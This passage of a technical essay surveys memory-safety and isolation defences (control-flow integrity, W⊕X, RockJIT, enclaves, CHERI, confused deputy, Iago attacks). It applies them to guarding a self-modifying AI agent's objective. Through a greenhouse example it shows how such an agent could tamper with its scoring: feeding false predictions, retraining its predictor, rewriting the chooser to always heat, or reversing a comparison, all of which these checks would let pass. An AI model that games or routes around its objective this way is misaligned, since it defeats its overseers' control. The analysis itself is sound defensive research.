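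Compilers had produced many of the fragments by accident. Instructions on Intel's x86 processors vary in length, and Shacham compares them to English printed without spaces, where a reader who starts in the wrong place can find "dress" inside "address". Roemer and colleagues also achieved code reuse on SPARC, even though its instructions all have a fixed length and alignment, and wrote a compiler that turns programs in a simple high-level language into lists of addresses. They conjecture that any large enough body of code on any processor will contain enough fragments for this. This is another reason for Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small, because a small program contains less code to reuse.

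Molnar (2005) foresaw much of this two years before Shacham's paper in *The "Turing Attack"*, a message to the Linux kernel mailing list. He argued that small pieces of existing x86 code might add up to an "accidental" computer, though he knew of nobody who had built one. He was at least as concerned about intentional ones, such as the interpreters that many programs contain. For example, somebody had written a game in the configuration language of the mail program Sendmail. Molnar accused PaX of overstating its protection, but later that day he withdrew part of the charge and accepted that PaX's categories were consistent if "code" meant machine code.

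Roemer and colleagues acknowledge that, on most systems, an attacker does not need a Turing-complete set of code fragments. A program on these systems can ask the operating system to change the permissions on its own memory, so an attacker can use a short chain of existing functions to make some memory executable and then run injected code. The Turing-complete set matters only where the protections cannot change, as on the iPhone and one model of voting machine. The greenhouse's scoring function would have the same weakness if the program included an update routine that could make the function's storage writable.

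### Weird machines

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* gives a general account of these attacks. A programmer imagines an ideal machine with a definite set of states and rules for moving between them, then writes a program that imitates it on a real computer, which has far more states. Some of the computer's states correspond to states of the ideal machine, and some are brief steps between them. The rest, which Dullien calls weird states, correspond to nothing the programmer intended.

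A program that enters a weird state usually keeps running, and each new input makes its code apply operations designed for valid states to a state that has no valid meaning. The inputs work like instructions for a new computer, the weird machine, which nobody designed. An exploit is a program for this machine that violates a security property of the ideal machine. Return-oriented programming is one way to program a weird machine, but Dullien stresses that attackers often don't need to divert control flow.

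Nobody designed the weird machine, so attackers have to discover its instructions as they go. Defenders have the same difficulty when they try to show that it can do no harm. Dullien lists bugs in Sendmail and the Apache web server that many experts judged impossible to exploit until somebody exploited them.

Dullien also shows that harmlessness is sometimes provable. His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. Passwords are 32 bits long, so about 4.3 billion are possible, and an attacker should have no better way to get another user's secret than guessing. Dullien then lets the attacker pause the server at any moment and flip any one bit of its memory outside the processor's registers.

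Dullien wrote the server in two ways. One version keeps its records in linked lists, where each record also stores the address of the next. Changing one bit of an address makes the server read its memory out of step and treat a secret as a password, and a few ordinary messages then extract the other user's secret. The other version keeps its records in a plain array with no stored addresses. Flipping a bit in it can change a password or a secret, create a duplicate password or blank out an entry. Dullien proves that an attacker who cannot flip a bit could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra messages, so the bit flip gives a negligible advantage against 4.3 billion possible passwords. The proof relies on two lemmas that he leaves the reader to check against the code. The array version is also slower because it searches the whole array. The two versions do the same job, and the choice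 of data structure alone determines whether one flipped bit breaks the server's security.

Both versions always followed their intended control flow. The successful attack on the linked lists was a data-only attack, which rules about execution order do not prevent.

### Intact code and intended behaviour

Designers of AI agents could make the mistake that Roemer and colleagues found in W⊕X. Checking that every byte of the objective component is unchanged shows which instructions are present, but not the order in which they run or the data they run on. Those depend on the stack, the stored records and the inputs, all of which have to change for the program to work. In the overwritten-return example, the whole greenhouse program, including the chooser, would pass this check even though the heater ignored the scores.

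Checking the source code establishes even less. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) recalls a lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a doctored version of a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. The doctored compiler inserted a back door into the login program. It also inserted the malicious code into any new compiler it compiled, so recompiling from clean source did not remove that code. A scoring function stored as read-only source text is vulnerable in the same way if the agent can change the tools that turn the text into a running program.

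### An attacker with permission to edit

All these attackers began outside and needed a bug to get in. PaX's design document starts from a bug that lets the attacker read and write the program's memory. A self-modifying agent needs no such bug. Roesner and Kohno study three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents. Each tests itself on benchmark tasks, then rewrites its own prompts, tools or surrounding code to do better, while the language model inside stays fixed. Such systems normally improve by editing the code that calls the objective.

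*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) makes the difference precise. It defines a component's context as the code that calls it and the inputs it receives. An attack is an exploit only if it makes the compiled component behave in a way that no context could have produced under the rules of the original programming language. In one example, a program looks up one user's record by number. Its compiled form accepts arbitrary text, so a crafted input can make it return everyone's records, which no legitimate context could do. The paper adds that if a context may already run arbitrary code, using return-oriented programming to start another program may not count as an exploit, because the context could have started that program directly.

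By this definition, an agent that rewrites the greenhouse's predictor to submit false temperatures has not carried out an exploit. The new predictor is a legitimate context, and the scoring function responds to it exactly as the function's source code specifies. Even a flawless compiler and a memory-safe language would not prevent this.

Several standard defences become less effective when an agent can edit the program, because this greatly changes the assumptions behind them. In *SoK*, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert call a defence fragile if it tends to fail when its assumptions change. W⊕X would not stop an agent from editing the chooser's source file and restarting the program, because PaX left new executable files to the system's access controls. It would block an agent that generated new machine code in its own memory while running, but some legitimate programs also need to do this, and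 PaX came with a tool for exempting them. PaX also randomised where code sat in memory, so that attackers had to guess addresses and would probably crash the program, alerting its operators. An agent that can read its own code does not need to guess addresses, and a working edit would not crash the program.

The lessons about reuse are more relevant to an agent with fewer permissions. Suppose a designer forbids the agent to write code and lets it only call approved functions, in any order and with any arguments. The agent is then in roughly the same position as a return-to-libc attacker. Reviewing each function separately cannot show what the functions can do in combination, and the designer may wrongly assume, as earlier defenders did, that a sequence of calls can do little or that removing a few dangerous functions is enough. If one of the approved functions is an interpreter, the agent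 can write programs after all, as Molnar and pageexec both recognised.

Dullien's proof applies only in part, because it assumes that the server's program cannot change, but here the agent may edit some of the code. His method could still help protect data that the objective relies on, such as a record of past scores, if the designer can find a layout in which an attacker gains no more by corrupting the data than by sending ordinary requests. That guarantee is strong for the password server, where an ordinary user can only guess, but much weaker for an objective component, where an ordinary caller can already submit a false prediction.

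The older results apply much more directly if the designer prevents the agent from editing both the objective and the code that calls it. Like Shacham's attacker, the agent then needs a bug to get into that part of the system.

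## Control-flow integrity: what it guarantees and where it stops

Control-flow integrity (CFI) defends against code-reuse attacks by restricting where a running program may jump. In *Control-Flow Integrity: Principles, Implementations, and Applications*, Abadi, Budiu, Erlingsson and Ligatti (2005) defined it as a policy that a running program must follow a path through a control-flow graph determined ahead of time. The graph may come from analysis of the source or machine code, from records of earlier runs, or from a handwritten security policy.

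Abadi and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had full control of the program's data memory and asked what a defender could still guarantee, so CFI does not try to prevent memory corruption.

### Labels and checks

Many calls and jumps have a fixed destination written into the instruction, so a tool can check them against the graph once, before the program runs. In a computed transfer, the program reads the destination from memory or a register as it runs. Returns work this way, and so do calls through a function pointer, which is the stored address of the function to run. Only computed transfers need a check while the program is running.

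Abadi and colleagues illustrate the check with a sorting program. Its main function, `sort2`, sorts one list in ascending order and another in descending order. Each time, it calls a general-purpose function, `sort`, and passes it a pointer to a comparison function. The pointer is to `lt` (less than) for the first list and `gt` (greater than) for the second. To compare two items, `sort` calls whichever function the pointer points to.

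CFI places an arbitrary numeric label at every legitimate destination of a computed transfer. It also adds a check just before each transfer to confirm that the destination has the expected label.

| Computed transfer | Permitted destinations | Expected label |
|---|---|---|
| `sort` calls the comparison function | The start of `lt` and the start of `gt` | 17 |
| `lt` or `gt` returns | The point in `sort` just after that call | 23 |
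| `sort` returns | The two points in `sort2` just after its calls to `sort` | 55 |

If the label matches, the program continues; otherwise it stops. If an attacker overwrites the pointer with the address of a library function that starts other programs, the attack fails because that function does not begin with label 17. But if the attacker replaces `lt` with `gt`, the check passes because both functions have the same label, and the first list is sorted in reverse order. Similarly, `sort` may return to either of the points labelled 55, regardless of which call invoked it.

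Intel's processors had no label instruction in 2005, so the prototype put each label inside a prefetch instruction, which has no effect on a program's results. For returns, the added code copies the return address from the stack into a register, checks the copy and jumps to it, because an attacker could change the address on the stack between the check and the jump.

A rewriting tool inserts the labels and checks into finished machine code. The tool is complicated, but nobody has to trust it, because a much simpler verifier confirms that every label and check is in the rewritten code. This comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the trusted part completely.

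### The theorem and its assumptions

In a companion paper, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, in *A Theory of Secure Control Flow*, prove that the checks work on a simplified machine. A state of this machine has four parts: the code memory *C*, the data memory *D*, the registers *R*, and the program counter *p*, which holds the address of the next instruction. The machine can change state in two ways. In a normal step, it executes the instruction at *p*. In an attacker step, written →ₐ, somebody interferes:

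(*C*, *D*, *R*, *p*) →ₐ (*C*, *D*′, *R*′, *p*)

An attacker step can change the data memory to any *D*′ and the registers to any *R*′, except for three registers that the machine reserves for the checks. It can't alter the code or the program counter. Attacker steps may come between any two instructions, as often as the attacker likes, and the theory doesn't require the changes to be computable.

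Let *G* be the control-flow graph and succ(*p*) the set of addresses to which *G* allows control to pass from *p*. The verifier must have confirmed that every destination of a computed jump in *C* has its label, that labels appear nowhere else in the code, that a check precedes every computed jump, and that no direct jump lands in the middle of a check. The theorem then covers every run that starts at address 0 and passes through states *S*₀, *S*₁, …, *S*ₙ, in any mixture of normal and attacker steps. For each *i* from 0 to *n* − 1:

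either *S*ᵢ →ₐ *S*ᵢ₊₁ and *p*ᵢ₊₁ = *p*ᵢ, or *p*ᵢ₊₁ ∈ succ(*p*ᵢ)

In other words, an attacker's interference leaves the program at the same instruction, and every other step follows an arrow in the graph. The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. Code that the graph makes unreachable therefore never runs, whatever the attacker does to the data. The theorem does not limit what the data contain when permitted code runs, and Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems "do not directly say that nothing bad will ever happen".

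The guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

- **Unique labels.** The bit pattern of a label must not occur anywhere else in the code, apart from the checks themselves. Otherwise a jump could land on an accidental match.
- **Non-writable code.** The program must not be able to change its own code while it runs, because an attacker could then overwrite a check.
- **Non-executable data.** The processor must not run data as code. Otherwise an attacker could write the right label into data memory, put instructions after it, and pass the check.

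CFI assumes that code can't be written and data can't be executed. W⊕X enforces both, so CFI complements W⊕X rather than replacing it. The checks also need registers that the attacker can't reach, and the program must not make system calls that turn data into code or make code writable. Abadi and colleagues later replace the assumption of non-executable data with further checks, which confine every write to data memory and every computed jump to code memory. This version still assumes that the attacker can't change the code directly.

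### Slowdown and early tests

The prototype slowed a standard set of processor-heavy benchmark programs by 16 per cent on average, with a range of 0 to 45 per cent, and increased the size of the program files by about 8 per cent. A 2016 survey by Burow and colleagues found that most published slowdowns for CFI systems fell between 0 and 20 per cent. They considered the differences too close to measurement error to rank the systems, since research teams had used different machines and compilers.

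Abadi and colleagues also ran 18 buffer-overflow tests, adapted from another team's suite, and none succeeded under CFI. They then examined some well-known real attacks by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped most of them, including the Blaster and Slammer worms, but not the Nimda worm. Nimda relied on software misinterpreting a text string, such as a web address, and launching a command shell. The control-flow graph already included a path to that launch, so the attack didn't have to leave the graph.

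### Shadow stacks and the precision of the graph

A fixed graph cannot express the rule that a function should return to the call that started it, because the right destination changes from one call to the next. A shadow stack enforces this rule by keeping a second record of return addresses in memory that ordinary instructions cannot write to. Each call adds an entry, and each return must go to the address in the latest entry. The 2005 prototype kept its shadow stack in a separate hardware segment, and CFI and the shadow stack together slowed programs by an average of 21 per cent.

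The graph's precision also matters for calls and jumps. In coarse-grained CFI, all computed transfers share one or a few sets of permitted destinations. In fine-grained CFI, each transfer can have its own set. Coarse graphs are easier to obtain for commercial programs whose source code is unavailable, and checking transfers against them usually takes less computation.

In the greenhouse program's control-flow graph, every path to the heater includes both scoring calls only if returns match calls. If CFI uses a single label for all return points, the sensor reader can return to the point just after the second scoring call, and the chooser then makes its comparison without having scored anything. Giving each function's return points their own label prevents this. But both scoring calls are to the same function, so the first can still return to the point after the second, and the graph guarantees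 only one call. A shadow stack restores the guarantee of two. An intruder who controls the data memory can supply the scores that any skipped calls would have produced.

In practice, even fine graphs allow some jumps the program never needs. In an example from Burow and colleagues, a program sets a function pointer to `foo` in one branch and calls it, and sets the same pointer to `bar` in the other branch and calls it there. Each call should reach only one function, but an analysis that goes by the pointer's type will allow both calls to reach both functions. More careful analyses handle this case, but every known method leaves some unnecessary arrows in the graph of a realistic program.

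Developers of CFI systems often measured success by the average share of destinations that CFI ruled out, and nearly every system scored above 99 per cent. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015) explain in *Control-Flow Bending* why such a high score doesn't show that a program is secure. With 10 megabytes of executable code, a 99 per cent reduction leaves about 100,000 possible destinations, and an attacker may need only a few.

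### Hardware and operating systems in 2026

Abadi and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect hardware support for CFI in the near future. Processor designers have since adopted both of its main parts, in the form of landing pads and shadow stacks. A landing pad is a marker instruction on which a computed call or jump must land. *riscv control-flow integrity for usermode*, a set of changes to the Linux kernel from December 2025, lists the equivalent features on three families of processor:

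| Processor family | Landing pads | Shadow stack |
|---|---|---|
| x86 (Intel's design) | ENDBRANCH, part of Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) | Also part of CET |
| 64-bit Arm | Branch target identification (BTI) | Guarded control stack |
| RISC-V (an open design) | Zicfilp extension | Zicfiss extension |

Arm also has pointer authentication, which stores a short cryptographic code in the unused bits of an address and checks that code before the program uses the address. An attacker who overwrites a signed return address must also produce a matching code.

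These features protect a program only if the operating system and the compiler use them. By December 2025, Linux supported shadow stacks for ordinary programs on x86 and 64-bit Arm. The kernel maintainers had also accepted the RISC-V changes into their development branch, according to an automated notice on the kernel mailing list that month.

Landing pads have made less progress on x86. In February 2026, a developer in the mailing-list thread *RISC-V updates for v7.0* still wanted to support them for ordinary x86 programs, but wrote that this was becoming "an 'if' rather than a 'when'". One obstacle is that turning on the checks across a whole Linux distribution would break some of its many less common programs. The developer suggested an intermediate mode that would warn about unsuitable programs but let them keep running.

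Linux treats shadow stacks as a setting that can be enabled, disabled or locked, so an agent that builds and launches its own programs may be able to decide whether they run with this protection. Gupta (2026), who worked on the RISC-V support, explained in the same thread that x86 has its own control for this setting, while Arm and RISC-V share a general one. Another message in the thread proposed a single control for all forms of CFI.

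Intel's landing pads have no labels, so the graph is coarse, and a computed call may go to any function that starts with a pad. *riscv: fine grained hardware assisted kernel control-flow integrity*, a proposal from July 2025, is closer to the original design. The compiler puts a landing pad at the start of each function and labels it according to the function's signature, meaning the types of its inputs and result. In the sorting example, `lt` and `gt` would still share a label, because both take two whole numbers and return true or false.

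### Attacks that stay inside the graph

Two papers from 2014 showed that the destinations a coarse graph permits can include enough useful code for an attacker to assemble a program. *Stitching the Gadgets* (Davi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2014) studied five defences, including one that Microsoft distributed in its EMET security tool. It showed that return-oriented programming remained Turing-complete even under the strictest of the policies, and converted existing real-world exploits into versions that evaded the defences. *Out of control* (Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014) identified two new types of code fragment that looser forms of CFI allow, and used them in a working exploit against Internet Explorer.

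These defences may have failed only because their graphs were poor, so Carlini and colleagues studied the best graph that could exist. Under fully-precise static CFI, a program may make a transfer only if some run without an attack makes the same transfer, so removing any arrow from the graph would break intended behaviour. Nobody knows how to build such a graph, but any attack that succeeds against it would also succeed against every real graph that lets the program work. They also gave the attacker less power than the 2005 theorem does, allowing arbitrary changes to memory at only one moment in the run.

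Carlini and colleagues found that powerful attacks were still possible in five of the six real programs they examined. An attacker could perform Turing-complete computation using only calls to the standard library. Adding a shadow stack prevented arbitrary code execution in three of the six programs, a substantial but partial improvement. They concluded that CFI in its ideal form is neither completely broken nor totally secure.

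They call their technique control-flow bending, because the attacker bends the program's path without leaving the graph. Three of their examples show what the attacker might change:

- the argument to a function that launches programs, so that the usual call launches a different program;
- a flag that records whether the user is an administrator, so that the program takes a branch meant for somebody else;
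- a function pointer, so that a call goes to a different function on its approved list.

All three are data-only attacks in the broad sense, because they change data and use only permitted control transfers. Carlini and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for attacks in which the whole sequence of instructions could also have occurred in a run without an attack, and only the first example qualifies. Static CFI checks each transfer separately, with no record of why the program took a branch or where an argument came from.

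Control-flow bending may still redirect a pointer or a return address. *Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed that in at least some programs an attacker can perform arbitrary computation without changing any such control data. The attacker uses pieces of ordinary code that move or combine data, and loops that run those pieces repeatedly in a useful order. Hu and colleagues found 7,518 such pieces and 5,052 loops or similar dispatchers in nine programs. Eight of the nine had the pieces needed to simulate arbitrary computation, but the researchers confirmed that they could assemble them into a Turing-complete attack in only two.

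One of their three complete attacks changed the program's memory permissions. This is a particular problem for CFI because its theorem assumes that code stays non-writable and data stays non-executable. If a program contains a legitimate call that changes memory permissions, and an attacker can choose its arguments, the attacker may be able to remove those protections without first violating the control-flow graph. Abadi and colleagues knew of this danger and assumed that programs contain no such calls, so a designer who relies on CFI has to ensure that this is true.

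### The greenhouse program under CFI

Suppose that no one, including the agent, can edit the greenhouse program, but an intruder has found a bug that lets them write to its data. The chooser's calls and its final branch all have fixed destinations, so the only computed transfers are returns. CFI stops the intruder from redirecting a return straight to the instruction that turns on the heater, because that instruction lacks the right label. Adding a shadow stack ensures that the chooser runs the scoring function for both actions before it reaches its decision.

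For code that stays fixed, this comes close to Anderson's requirement that the check must always be invoked. Abadi and colleagues point out that a designer can insert a security check before each sensitive operation, and CFI stops the program from jumping over it. They also describe stricter rules that a protected record of past transfers would make possible, such as a rule that one function may run at most as often as another. In the greenhouse, such a rule could prevent the heater switch from running more often than the scoring function.

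None of this ensures that the scoring function receives true arguments. The intruder can wait for the sensor reader to return 14, then change the stored temperature to 25. The predictor then returns 30 for heating and 24 for waiting, the scores are −10 and −4, and the heater stays off. Alternatively, the intruder can overwrite the two scores just before the comparison. Every instruction runs in its approved order in both cases, and the 2005 theorem explicitly allows both changes.

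The problem is larger when the predictor is a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of stored numbers called weights. Retraining changes the weights but can leave the code and its control-flow graph unchanged. An agent allowed to retrain its predictor could therefore produce the false predictions described in the privilege-level argument while the program still satisfies CFI.

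An agent that can rewrite the code that calls its objective also breaks the assumption of non-writable code. Abadi and colleagues explain that they needed some limit on code changes because an attacker without one could "trivially create new code (outside the original CFG) and trigger its execution", where CFG stands for control-flow graph. Their theorem assumes an attacker who has full control over data but cannot change code, which a self-modifying agent can do by design.

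The agent might instead edit the source code, rebuild the program and restart it. The new code is non-writable while it runs, and the theorem holds again, but for a new graph. If the new code is the one-line chooser that always heats, its graph omits the scoring function, and CFI will enforce that graph as strictly as the old one.

The designer could keep the original graph and reject any program that does not match it. This would exclude the one-line chooser. It would also exclude a useful improvement, a chooser that considers opening the roof vent, because that needs at least five new arrows: a call to the predictor, a call to the scoring function, a return from each, and a branch to the vent. The check would still accept a chooser that keeps all twelve original arrows but reverses the comparison in the last line, so that it heats when heating has the worse score.

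### Checking new code before it runs

Web browsers have a version of the same problem. To run JavaScript quickly, Google's JavaScript engine, V8, translates programs into machine code while they are running, which is called just-in-time compilation. V8 installs new code about 50 times a second. Such engines have often kept this code in memory that is both writable and executable, which violates W⊕X.

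One remedy is to let an untrusted program write new code but let only a trusted component install it. *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code* (Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues) added this to Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted machine code in the Chrome browser. The program prepares the new code in ordinary data memory and asks the trusted component to install it. That component copies the code into private memory, where the program cannot change it, and then inspects it. If the code passes, the component copies it into executable memory, which the program can run but cannot write to directly.

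Native Client enforces a coarse control-flow graph, in which computed jumps may go to the start of any 32-byte block of code. The slowdown was close to zero for one language system on 32-bit processors but averaged between 51 and 60 per cent for V8 on 64-bit processors.

*RockJIT* (Niu and Tan, 2014) uses a more precise control-flow graph for most of the system. It builds on Niu and Tan's earlier design, *Modular control-flow integrity*, in which each separately compiled part of a program has its own graph. When the parts are combined, their graphs are merged into a table that the run-time checks consult. RockJIT treats each new piece of machine code as another part to add. The earlier design slows programs by around 5 per cent, according to Penn State's project page.

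RockJIT runs a verifier on new code before installing it. Every computed jump must come with a check against the table, and every computed write to memory must stay inside the sandbox, the restricted area in which the compiler and its output run. No jump may land in the middle of an instruction or skip a check. The code may use only a limited set of instructions, which excludes direct requests to the operating system. If the code passes, RockJIT copies it into place and then updates the table. Until the update, no computed jump can reach the new code, so another part of the program can't run it before it has been fully copied.

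RockJIT slowed V8 by 14.6 per cent, including 1.7 percentage points from the verifier, and required changes to about 800 lines of V8's code. Niu and Tan also wrote that nobody knew of a return-oriented attack on fine-grained CFI, a claim that *Control-Flow Bending* made out of date a year later. Their division of trust has held up better. The compiler is large and likely to contain bugs, so RockJIT does not rely on it to produce safe code. Even if an attacker corrupts new code before it is submitted, that code still has to pass the verifier's checks.

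With this approach, an agent could rewrite its callers however it liked, and a small verifier would decide what could run. The verifier needs a new control-flow graph for the rewritten code. In RockJIT, it works out some permitted destinations from the code itself, and the compiler supplies others along with the code. The verifier confirms that each destination is the start of a complete instruction, together with any check that belongs to it, but does not test whether allowing control to go there serves the program's purpose.

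This is reasonable for a browser, where the danger is that code will escape its sandbox, and RockJIT's rules address that danger whatever the new code is for. But if an agent took the compiler's place, it would propose its own control-flow graph to a verifier that approved any well-formed graph. The chooser that always heats would pass, because its instructions are valid and its jumps go to permitted targets.

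Someone other than the agent would therefore have to decide which new graphs are acceptable. A person could review each one, if the agent didn't rewrite itself too often, or write a rule for the verifier to apply every time, such as that every path to the heater switch must pass through the scoring function. Neither RockJIT nor Native Client has such a rule, and even this one would allow the chooser with the reversed comparison. The verifier and its rule would also have to be out of the agent's reach. RockJIT keeps its verifier outside the sandbox that holds the compiler, because a compiler that could rewrite the verifier could approve its own code.

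## Isolating the objective in a separate process, machine or enclave

Like RockJIT's verifier, an objective must be kept where the code it evaluates cannot rewrite it. Isolation means placing a component where other code can reach it only through a defined interface. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a component a protected subsystem, whose data only its own programs can access and whose programs outside code can call only at designated entry points. They also define complete isolation, in which no information or control passes between compartments. Complete isolation would protect an objective but make it unusable, because the objective has to receive descriptions of outcomes and return scores.

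### Six boundaries

The table lists six ways to build such a boundary, roughly from weakest to strongest, though the order depends on what the agent already controls. An enclave, for example, is most useful when the agent may have taken over the operating system. Hardware capabilities come last because they work at a finer scale than the others and can be combined with them.

| Boundary | What enforces it | What the designer must trust | Small enough to analyse completely? |
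|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The operating system's kernel, with the processor's memory protection | The whole kernel and every account that can override it | Rarely; a few very small kernels are |
| Container | The same kernel | The kernel and the software that sets up the container | Rarely |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, with help from the processor | The hypervisor and the host software around it | Rarely; Amazon has built one core component that is |
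| Separate computer | Physical separation | The software that handles incoming messages, and everyone with remote access | Depends on that software |
| Enclave | The processor | The processor, its manufacturer and the code in the enclave | The enclave's code can be; the processor is not |
| Hardware capabilities (CHERI) | The processor | The processor and the software that hands out permissions | Depends on that software |

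All six can meet Anderson's requirement that the component be tamper-proof, as long as the trusted parts work, but none meets his requirement that it always be invoked. An agent can't easily skip the boundary's own checks, but code on the agent's side still controls whether anything is sent to the objective.

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sets up tables of which memory each process may use, and the processor blocks any access outside them. If the greenhouse's scoring function ran in its own process, an intruder who could overwrite all of the chooser's data still could not access the scorer's. But an administrator's account can usually override this protection, so the agent must have no way to get into one. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that questions about access go several levels deep. To find out whether a user could access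 a file, one has to check whether the user can change the list of who may access it, then whether the user can change who may change that list, and so on.

A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates by giving them a separate view of the machine's files, network and other processes. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests whether language models can prove mathematical conjectures, uses containers to protect its grader. The agents work in one container, where they can run any command and so could tamper with the proof software or the statement they have to prove. A separate container, with a clean copy of the software, compiles the submitted proof. A checker then compares the result with its own copy of the statement and replays every step. The designers still have to trust the checker, the small core of the proof software and the container boundary, which normally depends on a kernel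 that the containers share.

A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, called virtual machines. Each has its own kernel, so a flaw in the agent's kernel no longer exposes an objective kept in a different virtual machine. *ProofStudio* (2026) describes a website that runs proof-checking software for its users. Because a submitted proof can contain hostile code, each copy of the software runs in a virtual machine with no network connection and exchanges data through a single dedicated channel. The site's designers acknowledge that the isolation is not formally verified, since it depends on the host's other software.

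Two flaws published in 2026 show how much that dependence matters. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, a notice to the university's computing staff, describes a 16-year-old Linux vulnerability that let someone with full control of one virtual machine take over the host and every other virtual machine on it. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported another flaw, Zapscape, that also let an attacker escape to the host. Both required the host to offer nested virtualisation, which lets customers run virtual machines inside their virtual machines. If an agent and its objective shared such a host, either flaw could have given the agent control of the objective.

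If the objective runs on a separate computer, it shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with the agent. That computer still has to read the agent's messages, and a bug in the code that reads them can let an attacker in. The computer also needs updates and other maintenance, so the agent must not hold a password or key that would let it log in as the maintainer.

An enclave is a protected area of memory where a program can run while the processor blocks access by all other software on the machine, including the operating system's kernel. Intel's version is called SGX, and the "secure world" of Arm's TrustZone does a similar job. A designer might choose an enclave if the agent administers its own machine and the objective has to run there.

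CHERI, which began as a project of SRI International and the University of Cambridge, can isolate parts of a single program from each other. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number, and a program with the wrong number may reach memory it should not access. CHERI replaces the pointer with a capability, which combines the address with the limits of the memory it covers and the operations it permits. The processor checks these on every access. It also keeps a hidden tag that marks a capability as genuine, and clears the tag if the capability is tampered with, so a program cannot forge one. The chooser could then hold a capability to call the scoring function but none to change the function's memory.

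Adapting existing programs to CHERI takes little work. In one trial, developers changed only 0.026 per cent of six million lines of C and C++. But programs must be recompiled to benefit, and they need new processors. Arm's Morello board remains a research prototype, although several companies have announced CHERI designs for embedded devices.

### The confused deputy

The case for capabilities is much older than CHERI. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write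 in that directory, and the output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, but could not specify which one to use. Hardy points out that its code was correct when written and became wrong when the staff added the permission. Making the compiler check file names would not have worked well, because the list of sensitive files kept changing and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

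In Hardy's solution, the user passes the program a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A capability both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so a user with no right to change the billing records has no capability for them to pass. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later proved that capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control and gave the first formal definition of a program being free of confused deputy attacks.

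An isolated objective is likely to become a confused deputy because it often has privileges that its callers lack. A grader may be able to read hidden test answers and write to the official record of scores. If it also lets callers choose a file for error messages, a caller could name the score record, and the grader would write to it. The boundary would not stop this because the grader has permission to change the record. The designer can prevent this by giving the grader a capability for the record and requiring callers to supply their own capabilities for everything else. But capabilities only control what a caller can affect, so a caller with the right ones can still submit a false temperature.

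### Iago attacks

Protected programs also rely on information from outside, which may be false. In *Iago Attacks*, Checkoway and Shacham (2013) studied systems that protect an application from a hostile operating system. One of these, Overshadow, encrypts the application's memory whenever the kernel is running and detects any change to it, so the kernel can't read the application's data or alter it unnoticed. But the kernel still handles the application's system calls, which are requests for services such as memory and files, and it can return any number in response. By choosing these numbers, a hostile kernel can make the application act against its own interests.

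Checkoway and Shacham built a malicious version of Linux and tested it on unmodified programs. By carefully choosing its answers to a program's requests, it could make a program that used the standard memory-allocation function carry out arbitrary computation, using return-oriented programming. This worked even on a program that only requested 100 bytes of memory. In another test, an encryption server disclosed its secret key. The researchers used an abstract model of the protection and did not claim to have broken Overshadow itself.

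Some of the dangerous answers looked harmless, such as a process's ID number. The Apache web server used each process's ID to help make its random numbers differ from those of other processes. A kernel that gave two processes the same ID and the same time could replay a recorded connection, so a single payment might go through several times. A safeguard that kept the IDs reliable for identifying processes might not have prevented this, because Apache was also using them to generate random numbers.

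A fixed objective called by hostile code is in nearly the same position as a protected application running on a hostile kernel. The code that the agent can rewrite corresponds to the kernel, and a sensor reading or prediction corresponds to the answer to a system call. In both cases the memory protection never fails, and the damage comes from values that the interface permits. Checkoway and Shacham conclude that even a perfect mechanism of this kind "is not, by itself, sufficient to secure these applications". The false predictor in the privilege-level argument exploits the same weakness.

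The greenhouse's scoring function is less exposed in one respect than the applications Checkoway and Shacham studied. It takes one number, returns another and makes no system calls, so a caller can give it a false number but has little chance of taking control of it. Checkoway and Shacham say that systems with a similarly narrow interface may not be vulnerable to their attacks, and they recommend writing protected software specifically for the purpose. A grader that runs the agent's code or reads pages of its text has a much wider interface.

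The scoring function is less able to check its inputs than a small trusted program is to check a kernel's answers. Earlier researchers had suggested that such a program could check the answers more easily than it could compute them. Checkoway and Shacham thought the difference might be smaller than people expected, since checking how a kernel manages memory may require fully understanding the kernel's methods. Checking a forecast of next hour's temperature is at least as hard, because it may require a second predictor as good as the first.

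### What later research found about enclaves

Enclaves have the same problem, because they still depend on the host's operating system for files and network connections. *SGX-LKL* (2019) lists three ways this interface can fail: calls to the host may leak sensitive data, the presence or absence of a call may reveal what the enclave is doing, and a malicious host may return answers that corrupt the enclave's work. *A Tale of Two Worlds* explains that the support software inside an enclave must clean up the processor's state and check the data buffers every time control crosses the boundary.

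*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) collects recent examples of flaws in isolated programs. A sample program for SGX trusted a pointer supplied by the host, so the host could forge a session and choose the key that encrypted the user's data. A password generator for TrustZone could issue the same one-time password twice if it kept its counter in the untrusted file system. An objective that stored its past scores on the agent's disk would be similarly vulnerable.

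Dongol also gives a precise test for whether moving some functions out of an enclave is safe. The test compares the divided program, O, with a reference program, V, that keeps every function inside. For a run τ, let *T*(τ) be the list of trusted inputs, and let *TE*(τ) be the list of trusted inputs and effects in the order they occur. Suppose two runs of O satisfy

*T*(τ₁) = *T*(τ₂) and *TE*(τ₁) ≠ *TE*(τ₂).

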